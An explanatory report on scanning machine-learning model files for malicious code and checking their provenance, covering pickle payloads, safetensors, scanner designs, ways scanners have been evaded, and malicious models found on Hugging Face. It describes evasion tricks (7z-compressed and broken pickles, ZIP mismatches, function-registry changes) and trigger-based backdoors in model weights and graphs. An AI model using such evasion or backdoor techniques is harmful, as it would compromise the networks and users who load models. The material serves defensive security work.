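# Scanning AI Model Files for Malicious Code and Provenance in Defense Supply Chains

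## What is in a model file, and why opening one can run code

An AI model is distributed as one or more files, which a program has to open before the model can run. Defense organizations get these files from public collections and from vendors. Some common file formats let the file's author run commands on the computer that opens it. A model scanner inspects a model file for malicious code or tampering, usually without loading it. Signatures and records of origin are used to check where the file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. How much any of these checks can establish depends on what the file contains.

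### What the file holds and how it travels

Most of a model file consists of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The model turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights determine the result. The weights are useless without a description of which calculation follows which. Engineers call this description the architecture or the computation graph; here we call it the structure. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), describes a model as a pairing of code and weights. A complete package usually also includes settings, such as the image size the model expects, and sometimes program code.

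Serialization means writing a program's objects to a file, and deserialization means rebuilding them from that file. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe several ways to serialize a model. A developer can use the programming language's own format, which in Python is called pickle. A numerical library may also have its own format, but then everyone who uses the model needs the code that trained it. Or the developer can package the weights and structure together, as the training libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow allow. A PyTorch archive may contain a pickle, and a TensorFlow package may include a "Lambda layer", a step in the model's structure that can run arbitrary code.

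Developers typically upload the finished file to a model hub, a public site for sharing and downloading models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted more than 1.8 million models when *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied it, and companies download models from it both directly and through internal mirrors. Training from scratch is expensive, so a second developer often downloads a model, retrains the last few steps for a new task and uploads the result. A third may reduce the precision of the weights so the model fits on smaller hardware. Each writes a new file. Staff at a defense organization may download a model from a hub themselves, or a vendor may deliver a product that contains one. In both cases, the file enters a defense network and somebody there opens it.

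### How a pickle runs code

A model saved as a pickle is closer to a recipe than to a passive record like a spreadsheet. Python's *"Executable documentation" for the pickle module* describes a pickle as a program for a virtual "pickle machine", a very simple computer that exists only in software. The machine follows the instructions once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It keeps its working material on a stack, a pile of objects that instructions can add to or take from, and keeps objects it will need again in a numbered store called the memo. The program has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

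This is harmless for plain data. To rebuild a list of two numbers, the machine puts an empty list on the stack, then a marker, then the two numbers. The next instruction moves everything above the marker into the list, and STOP returns the list to the program that opened the file.

The risk comes from how a pickle handles objects that the pickle machine has no instruction for, such as those of types that programmers define themselves. According to the manual page for Python's *pickle* module, the file stores functions and classes by name only, so the code that builds these objects must already be present on the receiving computer. The GLOBAL instruction, or its newer variant STACK_GLOBAL, imports the named function and puts it on the stack. REDUCE then takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

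Ordinary models need this machinery. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a small library that saves a tensor (a grid of numbers, used to store a model's weights) as a call to a function that reads the numbers from a file. The presence of REDUCE in a model file therefore does not by itself indicate an attack. The risk depends on which function it calls, and by default Python's loader will import any name it finds.

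Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a harmless demonstration. It adds 51 bytes to the front of a 43-byte pickle that holds a single line of text. The table shows how the machine runs the resulting file, leaving out three bookkeeping instructions.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports `exec`, a built-in function that runs a piece of text as Python code | `exec` |
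| MARK | Puts down a marker | `exec`, marker |
| UNICODE | Puts down the text `print("you've been pwned !")` | `exec`, marker, text |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a set of arguments | `exec`, arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls `exec` with those arguments, and the message appears on the screen | `None` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Puts down the text "my friend needs to know this" | `None`, text |
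| STOP | Hands the top item to the program that opened the file | `None` |

The program receives exactly the line of text it expected. The `None` left underneath it on the stack is the empty result of the call to `exec`, and nothing reads it. The attacker uses `exec` because a pickle can carry only the names of functions, so he cannot put a function of his own into the file. He can still include text and name a function that runs it as code. That text can be any length and can use Python's loops and conditions, so the pickle machine's lack of them is no protection.

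To make the file harmful, an attacker only has to change the text and the function. Python's manual gives an even shorter pickle that imports `os.system`, which passes commands to the operating system, and uses it to run `echo hello world`. Any other command that the user's account is allowed to run would also work. *Never a dill moment* (2021), an article from the security firm Trail of Bits, adds that GLOBAL is dangerous even without REDUCE, because importing a Python module runs the code at its top level. This method is more limited, since the victim's machine must already have a module that does something harmful when imported.

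PyTorch users usually load a model file with `torch.load`, and the attacker's code runs during that command, before the model has processed any input. In *ModelScan*, McRee (2025) inserted a command into a sentiment classification model to display the Google Cloud credentials stored on his own computer. The command ran and the model then gave the expected prediction, so a user who checked only its predictions would have noticed nothing wrong. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default that accepts only a short list of functions, but Kellas and colleagues found that some libraries switch it off so that their own models will load.

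These risks come from pickle's design, and a future patch will not remove them. In version 2.3, Python's maintainers gave up "any pretense" of safety for pickles from untrusted parties and removed the old safety tests from the loading code. In the current manual, they tell users to unpickle only data they trust.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle for storing weights. *Crate safetensors*, the library's documentation, describes the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is structured text that lists each tensor's name, the type of number it uses, its dimensions, and the positions where its data begin and end. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

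In a file with two grids of 1,024 by 1,024 weights at four bytes each, the header places the first grid at positions 0 to 4,194,304 and the second from there to 8,388,608. The loader copies the numbers from those positions into memory. It never looks up a function by name, because the format has no way to specify one. The header may also carry free-form notes, but only as text. Hugging Face requires that the listed tensors cover the data area without gaps or overlaps, and limits the header to 100 megabytes so that an oversized one cannot exhaust the computer's memory.

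PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code. This is true of the format, but the program that reads the file could still have a bug. Software that reads HDF5, an older format for scientific data, has had memory faults, for example. Such bugs are less likely in the safetensors library because it is much smaller, with about 400 lines of code against HDF5's 210,000 when its developers compared them, and because independent auditors have examined it.

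The format does not show what the weights do. According to its documentation, the library does not check tensor values, so a file may contain infinities or NaN (not-a-number) entries. A stricter check could establish only that each weight is a valid number. No file format can show whether training produced that number or somebody put it there later.

A safetensors file holds only weights, so the model's structure has to come from somewhere else. For an unusual model, that may be a Python script in the same folder, and running it means running a stranger's code even if the safetensors file is safe. The folder often also contains an old pickle copy of the same weights. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which the hub keeps each model) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 45 percent of them contained a pickle, and 21 percent offered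 the model in no other format. Repositories with both a pickle and a safetensors version drew 1.70 billion downloads a month. Those downloads are counted per repository, so the figure does not show how many users opened the pickle, but a "safetensors only" policy has to specify which file in the folder the software will load.

### Four threats

Pickle makes it easy to put code in a weights file that runs when the file is loaded, and safetensors removes this threat from the weights file. Such code leaves evidence that a tool can read, because the file must contain the names of the functions or the text that the attacker wants to run. Three other threats do not depend on the loader running any code.

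An embedded payload is malware or other foreign data hidden inside a model file. A pickle file can carry a second program after its STOP instruction and still load as usual, because Python's loader ignores any bytes after the end of the pickled object. The safetensors rule against gaps prevents this, but an attacker can still spread a payload across the weights, in the last digits of many numbers, where a small change need not affect the model's answers much. A payload does nothing until another program extracts and runs it. That program may arrive separately or be load-time code in the same file.

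Someone who breaks into a hub, or who has access to a storage server along the way, can also make unauthorized changes to a model's weights or structure. The altered file is well-formed and contains no added program, but it computes something different from what its maker intended. Comparing it with the original reveals the change immediately. Without the original, the change may be hard to detect, because an altered weight looks like any other weight.

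A behavioral backdoor is a hidden response in a model that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. For example, a model might identify vehicles in photographs correctly except when a small yellow square, the trigger, is in the corner of the picture, in which case it answers "truck". An attacker can add such a response by altering a finished model or by training it in from the start. In the second case, there is no clean original to compare the file with. Chaudhuri and colleagues regard it as humanly impossible to predict a model's behavior from its weights. They also point out that observation covers only a small fraction of all possible inputs, so a tester who does not know about the yellow square may never put one in a picture.

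The boundaries between these threats matter because a check for one can be mistaken for a check for all of them, and an attacker can combine them. Trail of Bits described code that runs when a model is loaded and alters it in memory depending on the computer's name, time zone or network address. The weights on disk would still match the original, and the model would misbehave only on machines the attacker chose.

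### Provenance and integrity

Provenance is the documented origin and history of a model, including who made it, what it was made from, and who changed it. Integrity means that the file has not changed since some reference point, such as when its maker signed it. Neither property makes a file safe, as the 94-byte demonstration file shows, though people tend to take both words to mean "safe".

A model file can contain the call to `exec` whether or not it has provenance and integrity. Suppose the file's author uploads it to a hub under her own name and signs it with her cryptographic key. A recipient checks the signature to learn who vouched for the file, and compares its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, to confirm that it is the file she posted. The file has provenance and integrity, and it still runs her code when he opens it. If he had found it on an unlabeled disk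 with a reliable hash taken the day before, it would have had integrity since that day but no provenance. If a colleague had altered a copy after she documented and signed the original, her account of where the model came from would still be true, but the copy would have lost its integrity.

Hugging Face makes the same reservation about signed uploads, which guarantee a file's origin but not its safety. It advises that users who know and trust the signer can reasonably trust the file. This is sensible, but it means judging the signer instead of the file, and an honest signer may have unknowingly built on someone else's backdoored model.

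## How model scanners inspect a file

Recipients who trust the signer of a model file still have to check whether the file calls a function like `exec`. A static scan looks for such calls by reading the file without running it. The developers of the main scanners publish documentation, and some also publish their code, so outsiders can see how the scanners classify a file.

### From the file to the verdict

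A pickle scanner identifies the file's format, unpacks any archive, reads the pickle instructions and extracts the names of the functions they import. It then compares those names with a list, grades the result and reports it. A malicious file can escape detection at any of these steps.

A file's extension is a poor guide to its format, so a scanner does better to look at the contents. For *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,125 files with extensions that suggested pickle from popular Hugging Face repositories. Hugging Face's own scan had no valid result for 1,266 of them, and the researchers found that 580 of those did not need pickle to load. Palo Alto Networks' commercial scanner identifies the format from the file itself and then chooses deeper checks to suit it, according to the company's *Understanding Model Security Rules*.

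The pickle is often inside an archive. A common PyTorch file is a ZIP archive containing a pickle named `data.pkl`. The PyPI documentation for *Fickling*, a scanner from Trail of Bits, lists eight layouts, including a TAR archive, several pickles stacked end to end, and a ZIP archive that holds Python source code as well as pickles. A file can be valid in two layouts at once, so a scanner that stops at the first match may inspect the wrong contents.

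Scanners read the instructions in different ways. According to its documentation, ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security firm Protect AI, reads the file byte by byte as if it were text and looks for signs of unsafe code. Fickling processes the instructions in its own version of Python's pickle virtual machine, which records function calls without making them.

How a scanner recovers the module and function names depends on the instruction that loads them. With GLOBAL, the names follow directly in the file. STACK_GLOBAL takes them from the stack, so the scanner has to track which strings the file put there earlier. EXT1, EXT2 and EXT4 give only a number, which Python looks up in a registry outside the file. Calls also take several forms. Qin and colleagues list four instructions besides REDUCE that construct objects from a class, and a fifth, BUILD, that can run an object's own code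 while restoring its contents.

The grades differ from tool to tool. ModelScan ranks each finding as critical, high, medium or low. Fickling gives the whole file one verdict, on a scale that has no grade for "safe". DefectDojo's *Fickling*, a guide to importing the tool's reports into a vulnerability-tracking system, lists the grades as likely safe, suspicious, likely unsafe, likely overtly malicious and overtly malicious.

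An automated gateway usually acts on a scanner's exit code, a number the program returns when it finishes, rather than on the report a person reads on a screen. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the documentation for the open-source tool PickleScan, defines 0 as no malware found, 1 as malware found and 2 as a failed scan. ModelScan uses the same codes and adds 3 for a run that received no supported files and 4 for a mistyped command. A gateway that blocks only on code 1 will admit every file that the scanner could not read.

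### Two files traced to their verdicts

In its 2021 article, Trail of Bits ran Fickling on a pickle that contained only a list with the number 1, the text "2", and a small table pairing 3 with 4. The pickle's instructions put an empty list on the stack, add the values and stop. None of them imports anything, so a scanner has no imported name to check against its list. Fickling translated the file into one line of Python, `result = [1, '2', {3: 4}]`, and reported that it had found no overtly unsafe code, but that the file might still be unsafe and nobody should open it if it came from an untrusted source.

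Trail of Bits then inserted a call that only prints "Hello World!". This added a line to the translation before the list, which was unchanged. The new line called `eval`, a close relative of `exec`, and stored the result as `_var0`. Fickling reported the call to `eval` as "almost certainly evidence of a malicious pickle file".

Newer versions of Fickling also support such a verdict by reporting that the file stores a result in `_var0` and never uses it. Hugging Face's demonstration file similarly left an unread `None` at the bottom of the stack. A legitimate model file calls functions to build parts of the model, so their results end up in the model, whereas an attacker usually wants only a call's side effects. An unused result is therefore a useful clue, but an attacker who knows about it could put the result in some unimportant part of the model.

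The harmless greeting still received a severe verdict because the scanner checked the function, not the text passed to it. PickleScan works the same way. On its developers' demonstration model, it reports the import of `eval`, names the pickle inside the archive that contains the import, and counts one infected file. ModelScan found no issues in McRee's sentiment classifier, but after he inserted the command that displayed his credentials, it flagged `system`, the function that ran the command, as critical.

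### PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling compared

These three open-source tools differ mainly in what they do with a function that their developers have never considered.

| | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files it reads | Pickles, ZIP archives containing them, NumPy files | Pickle-based files, TensorFlow SavedModel, Keras and H5 | Pickles and eight PyTorch layouts |
| Main rule | A denylist and an allowlist | A denylist | An allowlist, backed by a denylist |
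| Function on no list | Marks it "suspicious" without counting it as an issue | Reports nothing | Flags or blocks it |
| Result | Imports found and number of infected files | Separate findings, ranked by severity | One verdict with reasons |

Hugging Face uses PickleScan on its hub. Protect AI credits PickleScan as the inspiration for ModelScan, which also scans formats other than pickle. Of the 8,859 files in Qin and colleagues' collection with a valid Hugging Face result, 2,998 had the label "caution", which is PickleScan's middle grade. Someone has to decide whether a file with that label may enter the network.

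Fickling's developers started from the files that people actually use. As they explain in Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), they examined 3,000 pickles from the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories and found that most of them import the same few functions. A function can go on the allowlist only if it meets four conditions:

- It cannot run code or lead to code running, in any form.
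- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to ones already in memory.
- It cannot start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

The second condition is there because Python objects are linked through their attributes, and a file that can follow those links may get from a harmless object to a dangerous function without importing that function by name.

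Users can have Fickling inspect a file in advance, or they can add a line to the start of their program that makes Fickling check every import during loading and stop at the first one not on its allowlist. The second option is a restricted loader rather than a static scan. Either way, Fickling may reject a harmless model because it needs a function missing from the allowlist. Trail of Bits reports that its scanner passed 99 percent of clean files, but Qin and colleagues found that it flagged nearly all of theirs, which they attribute to a very narrow default list. Users can add exceptions, but they need someone who can judge whether each added function is safe.

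Judging functions by name also causes false alarms. Many image-detection models in the YOLO family use `getattr`, a function that fetches a named attribute of an object, to rebuild themselves. Attackers use it too, and all three scanners flag these models. Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, which examines how a file uses such functions. It records the file's steps symbolically, as Fickling does, and discards the routine ones. For one malicious model, this reduced 258 steps to two. DITTO then uses a language model to decide whether the remaining steps are a normal part of rebuilding a model. This is a sensible way to handle `getattr`, but the verdict now depends on a language model whose answers can vary between runs and whose input may include text written by the attacker.

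### Code in other formats

Pickle is the most direct way to put code into a model file, but Keras, TensorFlow and several other formats can also contain code.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has Lambda layers, whose code is stored in model files as compiled Python. JFrog's *keras safe mode bypass vulnerability* says that Keras 2.13 added a safe mode that refuses to load these layers by default. A scanner can detect a Lambda layer more easily than it can work out what the layer's code does. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT KERAS 100*, the company's scanner flags a Lambda layer that runs at loading even when it finds nothing malicious in it. Keras also allows custom layers, which the scanner detects by comparing each layer's name with the standard ones, according to the company's *PAIT KERAS 301*.

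TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model's structure as a graph of operators, the individual calculation steps. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 301* describes the format as including all the code needed to build the model, so the recipient needs nothing else to run it. Some standard operators can read and write files. Protect AI shows a ModelScan report on a model that contains both `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`, which together would let an attacker copy cloud credentials elsewhere. A model's creator can also define custom operators, and a scanner cannot determine what one does from an unfamiliar name. Palo Alto Networks offers a rule that either blocks all unknown operators or allows them all, so an organization with one legitimate custom operator has to allow unknown operators for every model in the same policy group.

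ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, stores a model as a graph of predefined operators. A malicious ONNX file is more likely to exploit the program that opens it than to contain its own code. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels*, the documentation for another commercial scanner, lists crafted ONNX files that gain access to other files on the computer. An attacker can also alter the graph so that the model gives false answers, and vendors call this a backdoor.

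Language models come with chat templates, small programs that arrange the user's messages into the text layout the model expects. They are usually written in a language called Jinja. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, can store the template in the same file as the weights. Palo Alto Networks gives a sample report on a GGUF file that failed two rules because the organization had not approved the format and the template contained `__class__`, a Python attribute that may let a template reach the rest of the interpreter. A scanner that read only the weights would have missed the second problem.

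Safetensors has a similar exception, because a settings file supplied with the weights may name a function for the loading library to call. Palo Alto Networks checks safetensors models for malicious settings of this kind.

Some models come with Python scripts stored beside their weights, and Hugging Face's loading library runs these scripts if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. HiddenLayer also warns of "repository sideloading", in which the loader fetches code or model files from an unexpected location. Hugging Face allows this as normal behavior, but checks on the original repository do not cover files fetched from elsewhere. A scanner would have to follow the reference to those files, and its result would hold only until someone changed them.

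### What commercial vendors claim, and which backdoor they mean

Protect AI sold a commercial scanner called Guardian alongside the free ModelScan. Palo Alto Networks acquired the company in 2025, and the current product is Prisma AIRS Model Security. An older copy of Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* advertises Guardian, while Palo Alto Networks' version has the same text but names Prisma AIRS instead. Some Palo Alto Networks pages still use the name Guardian.

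Besides looking for code, Prisma AIRS checks a model against the customer's policy. A customer can require an approved license, an approved storage location, or a publisher whose identity Hugging Face has verified. By default, Prisma AIRS approves safetensors and a few text formats and reports pickle as unapproved. This format rule may be the most useful one for a defense organization because it does not depend on recognizing an attack.

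HiddenLayer's categories include code that runs when a file is loaded, network requests, faulty archives and embedded payloads. It rates code that runs on loading as critical and embedded payloads as low in severity. JFrog, which sells software supply chain tools, lists 13 threats in *Machine Learning Model Threat Categories*. One covers files that contain suspicious code strings but are in a format that cannot run code when loaded. Cisco claims in *AI Supply Chain Risk Management* that its AI Defense product scans single files and whole repositories in minutes for malicious behavior, "model backdoors" and other vulnerabilities.

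These are the vendors' own descriptions, and the word "backdoor" needs particular care because there are two kinds of behavioral backdoor. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes backdoors in a network's weights from those in its architecture. An attacker builds an architectural backdoor from ordinary components of the structure, and it can survive even complete retraining, which replaces the weights. A scanner can look for the extra steps that an architectural backdoor leaves in the graph, but a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers among the model's other weights.

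When the vendors define "backdoor", they mean the architectural kind. Palo Alto Networks describes a parallel path from the model's input to its output that becomes active when a trigger appears. JFrog's *ONNX-BACKDOOR* describes hidden layers, structures that bypass key computations, and conditional paths, with a red pixel at a particular place in the image as the trigger. HiddenLayer calls its version a "graph payload". All three tie the check to ONNX files. HiddenLayer also uses "backdoors" in the ordinary computer-security sense, for malware hidden among the weights. In an undated datasheet, it claims to detect "malware, tampering & backdoors" without saying which sense applies. Cisco does not define the term on its product page.

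None of these published definitions would cover the yellow-square backdoor if someone had trained it into the weights, because the model's structure would be normal.

A positive result needs interpreting too. On one page, Palo Alto Networks says a flag means the model contains a backdoor. Its guide to the rules more cautiously describes a non-standard path that requires further investigation. The cautious reading is better. In July 2026, according to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, the scanner graded a model from NVIDIA's own Hugging Face account as "suspicious" on this rule. The model may have an unusual but legitimate design, and somebody has to inspect the graph to find out.

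### Why a denylist is never complete

A denylist can contain only the functions its maintainers have thought of, but an attacker can use any function installed on the victim's machine, including those in Python's large standard library and in machine learning packages. Trail of Bits argues that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library. Its staff tested this by uploading a pickle to Hugging Face that replaced the expected model with one from an attacker-controlled address. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it.

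PickleScan's maintainers face the same problem. In their code repository's notes, they ask contributors to update the lists whenever someone reports a detection failure. The release history in piwheels' *picklescan* shows eight versions between December 26, 2025 and March 2, 2026. Some of them may not have changed the denylist, but an organization that never updated the scanner would soon have had an old list. In a 2026 advisory, which the security firm Averlon reposted as *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp*, the person who reported a gap proposed six additions from the standard library. That person also called the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", because people can discover dangerous functions faster than maintainers can block them.

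The comparison itself can also fail. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10157* (2025) records that PickleScan required an exact match with a module name on its list, so an attacker could evade it by using a related name. The maintainers have since fixed this flaw.

A working allowlist avoids the need to know every dangerous function. Fickling also used a denylist, which before version 0.1.6 lacked a standard module that can start other programs. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-113* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Fickling rated files that used the module "likely safe". The allowlist should have caught such gaps, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) describes a bug that disabled it in the file-checking function up to version 0.1.11. Each check worked correctly on its own, but the denylist check ran first and marked every import as already reported, including those not on the denylist,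 so the allowlist check skipped them all. Version 0.1.12 fixed the bug, but anyone who had used the older versions to screen files had received little protection from the allowlist.

### When the scanner and the loader read different files

A scanner's verdict applies to the contents as the scanner parsed them. The framework that later loads the file, such as PyTorch, uses its own code to find and unpack the pickle, and may read the file differently. This can easily happen with ZIP archives because they record some details twice, once next to each stored file and once in a directory at the end. If these records conflict, one program may reject the archive while another ignores the conflict and opens it.

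The changelog for PickleScan 0.0.23, which Safety reproduces in its database of Python packages, lists two kinds of altered ZIP archive that crashed the scanner but still loaded in PyTorch. Qin and colleagues tried seven examples of mismatched loading from earlier research, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling failed to scan any of them. These failures are mostly a nuisance if a gateway rejects files it cannot scan, but they can let malicious files through if it blocks only confirmed malware.

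A scan that finishes normally but misses the attack is worse than one that fails to finish. Qin and colleagues built two files that first change Python's registry of numbered functions and then import a function by its number. A scanner that does not follow the change cannot determine which function Python will fetch. ModelScan finished scanning both files and reported nothing. PickleScan flagged them because it did not recognize the code that changes the registry, but it did not identify which function would run. Fickling failed to read either file because of a bug.

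DITTO reduces the mismatch by using the framework's own loader to find and unpack the pickle. It intercepts the pickle's instructions just before the framework would run them and passes them to its symbolic machine. If DITTO uses the right loader, these are the same instructions the framework would have run. By default, it chooses a loader by the file extension, which can be wrong, so the user may have to specify one. The approach also exposes the framework's unpacking code to an untrusted file. Qin and colleagues assume that this code is trustworthy, and a defense organization would have to decide whether to accept that assumption.

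### Opening the file in an isolated machine

Instead of reading a file, analysts can open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and watch what happens. This is called dynamic analysis. If the model starts another program or tries to contact a server, analysts can see it whatever the function is called, so gaps in a denylist matter less. If they use the same framework as the eventual user, the mismatch between scanner and loader largely disappears.

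Qin and colleagues used both methods. They loaded doubtful PyTorch files in an isolated container, a sealed-off environment on a shared computer, to find out whether the files were pickles. They also used a sandbox to check a sentiment model that an earlier dataset had labeled malicious. Its loading behavior was benign, which agreed with their manual inspection, so they removed it from their malicious set. They left another research tool, ModelTracer, out of their comparison because it opens the file before analyzing it, which they considered unsafe on a user's own machine. HiddenLayer claims to combine static and dynamic analysis but does not explain how in its datasheet.

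Static scanning takes far fewer resources than running a model in a sandbox. Protect AI says that ModelScan takes about as long as reading the file from disk, usually seconds, and the scan needs neither special hardware nor a working copy of the model's software. A sandbox needs the right version of the right framework and enough memory for the model, and files in Qin and colleagues' test collection were as large as 31.7 gigabytes. Someone also has to maintain the sandbox's isolation, because a flaw in it would let an attacker's code reach the protected network.

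A model file can show no malicious behavior in a sandbox and still contain malicious code. Code that checks the computer's name or network address can stay inactive until it reaches its target. A TensorFlow operator may do nothing until the model processes an input, so the test has to run the model as well as load it. Even then, code triggered by one particular input may never run. A static scan can find a suspicious function in a branch that the sandbox never reached, and a sandbox run can show what an unfamiliar function does.

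Given these costs, it makes sense to scan every file statically and use the sandbox only for those that the scanner flags, grades as uncertain or fails to read. The scan comes first because an analyst who opens an unscanned file on an ordinary workstation runs any code in it.

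## What has been found in public model collections

How often a scan finds anything depends on how many malicious files are in circulation. Researchers have counted them on public hubs, mostly Hugging Face, because anyone can download files there and outsiders cannot inspect a defense network.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats in popular Hugging Face repositories at ten points over about two years. At the last count, in March 2025, repositories with at least one pickle file had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. That figure was still rising two and a half years after safetensors appeared. Some of the rise reflects the growth of Hugging Face, since the number of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads went from 2,296 to 16,661. The 400 million or so monthly downloads from repositories that offered only pickle are more telling, because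 those users had no safer format to choose. Twenty-nine of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle.

Qin and colleagues surveyed 10,023 newer repositories, created between July 2025 and June 2026 and again with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files in only 929 of the repositories (9.3 percent). Repositories with any pickle files had about ten on average, so counting files makes the format look much more common than counting repositories does. Large publishers still use the format. A pickle-based model from OpenAI had 7.2 million downloads a month, and IBM and NVIDIA also had popular ones.

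Both the 9.3 percent and the 45 percent that Kellas and colleagues reported for March 2025 are shares of repositories. The latter figure is slightly inflated because Kellas and colleagues went by file extension, but the age of the repositories probably explains more of the difference. They counted every popular repository, regardless of age, while Qin and colleagues excluded repositories created before July 2025. The likeliest explanation is that most new publishers have moved away from pickle while older pickle models remain in heavy use.

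An organization that takes only recent models can still encounter pickle files. The makers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released all three models as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found retrained versions of them with an extra pickle file that held the training settings.

### Three cases from security companies

In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* described a PyTorch model called goober2 from a new user named baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. The code started a Unix shell or Windows PowerShell, depending on the operating system. JFrog was scanning every new upload several times a day. Its system flagged the file, and its staff then extracted the code with Fickling. The model was gone by the time JFrog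 published, and the company does not say how long it had been available.

This may not have been an attack. The code connected to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggested that researchers had made it. A user named star23 soon posted nearly identical models, and the page for one of them told people not to download it. Other users reported one of star23's models as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it, the only response by the hub that JFrog records. JFrog concluded that those users were victims, but people who had only inspected the file could have written the same reports. JFrog also let the code connect from an isolated decoy computer containing fake credentials. The other side sent no commands, and the connection ended after a day.

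ReversingLabs found two more reverse shells on Hugging Face in early 2025 and named the technique "nullifAI". The company's product flagged the files because they contained Python code that could start processes and open network connections. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked them as unsafe, probably because their maker had compressed them in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP and because the pickle inside was broken just after the malicious code.

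ReversingLabs tested the second trick by adding one stray byte near the end of a pickle that wrote a text file to disk. PickleScan stopped with an error and reported no dangerous function. Python ran the instructions in order, so it wrote the text file before failing on the stray byte.

ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickles. ReversingLabs does not give an upload date, so it is unclear how long the files were online. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* gives the same account, but its source is ReversingLabs' researcher, so it adds little independent confirmation. The danger to ordinary users was probably small, because a victim would have had to unpack the 7z file before `torch.load` could open it, and ReversingLabs thought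 the models looked like a proof of concept.

The files in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, a page last updated in July 2026, are harder to explain as a demonstration. While hunting for malicious pickles, Rapid7 found an account with four PyTorch files. Two of them were only 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model. When loaded, they fetched a script from a remote server and passed it to the command shell without saving it to disk. The script checked the computer's processor type and downloaded a matching program. A third file fetched its program from the same Hugging Face repository, so a network monitor would have recorded one more download from a site the user already trusted.

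That program was a beacon, which reports to a control server and waits for commands. It was built with a remote-control kit called VShell and reached its server through Cloudflare Tunnel, a relay service that hides the server's real address. Rapid7 notes that suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have used VShell, but modified copies circulate widely, so its use does not identify the uploader. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files when Rapid7 looked. Rapid7 does not say how long the files had been up, whether Hugging Face removed them or whether it changed anything in response.

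The hub's scanner missed the two models that were probably demonstrations and caught the files that installed working malware. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the hub scans files each time somebody changes a repository and shows a warning if it finds one unsafe. But JFrog pointed out in 2024 that users could still download a flagged model at their own risk.

### Wider searches

Three research teams have searched large parts of Hugging Face and checked by hand at least some of what their tools flagged. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2024) examined 705,991 repositories, of which 133,058 were empty. Over three months, the team identified 91 malicious models, uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024. Seventy-six used some form of pickle, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Ten came from the user star23 and contained reverse shells that pointed to servers in countries including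 Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The team also found nine malicious dataset-loading scripts, which a policy covering only model files would not have stopped. One of these scripts stole passwords saved in Chrome.

Newer searches involve loading model files and monitoring what they do. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a test of one such tool, RE-MOAT, on 77,974 model files from repositories last updated in 2025. The tool flagged 23 files, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious. Their behavior ranged from running system commands to opening reverse shells.

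Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, used a tool that records the requests a model makes to the operating system while loading and while processing an input. They ran it on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and confirmed 41 as malicious. They found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, or 10,000 on Kaggle. They kept scanning Hugging Face until August 19 and found 105 more malicious models.

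| Search | What it covered | Judged malicious | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 572,933 non-empty repositories, to July 2024 | 91 | 1.6 |
| RE-MOAT | 77,974 files from repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 | 2.9 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 models uploaded March to May 2026 | 41 | 3.9 |
| Ali and Case, continued | 224,164 models, to August 2026 | 105 | 4.7 |

The searches used different tools and counted different things, so the rising rate in the last column is not good evidence of a trend. They all found rates on the order of a few in every 10,000.

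Few of these files appear to have been serious attacks. Ali and Case classed only two of their first 41 as real-world malware, and two of the next 105. One of the first two, uploaded on March 27, 2026, was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2. Its page implied about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained a single command that opened a reverse shell. Its maker had used an old TAR-based PyTorch layout, which researchers had already shown could get past the hub's scanners. It stayed up for three days without any of them detecting it and was downloaded 108 times. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the report.

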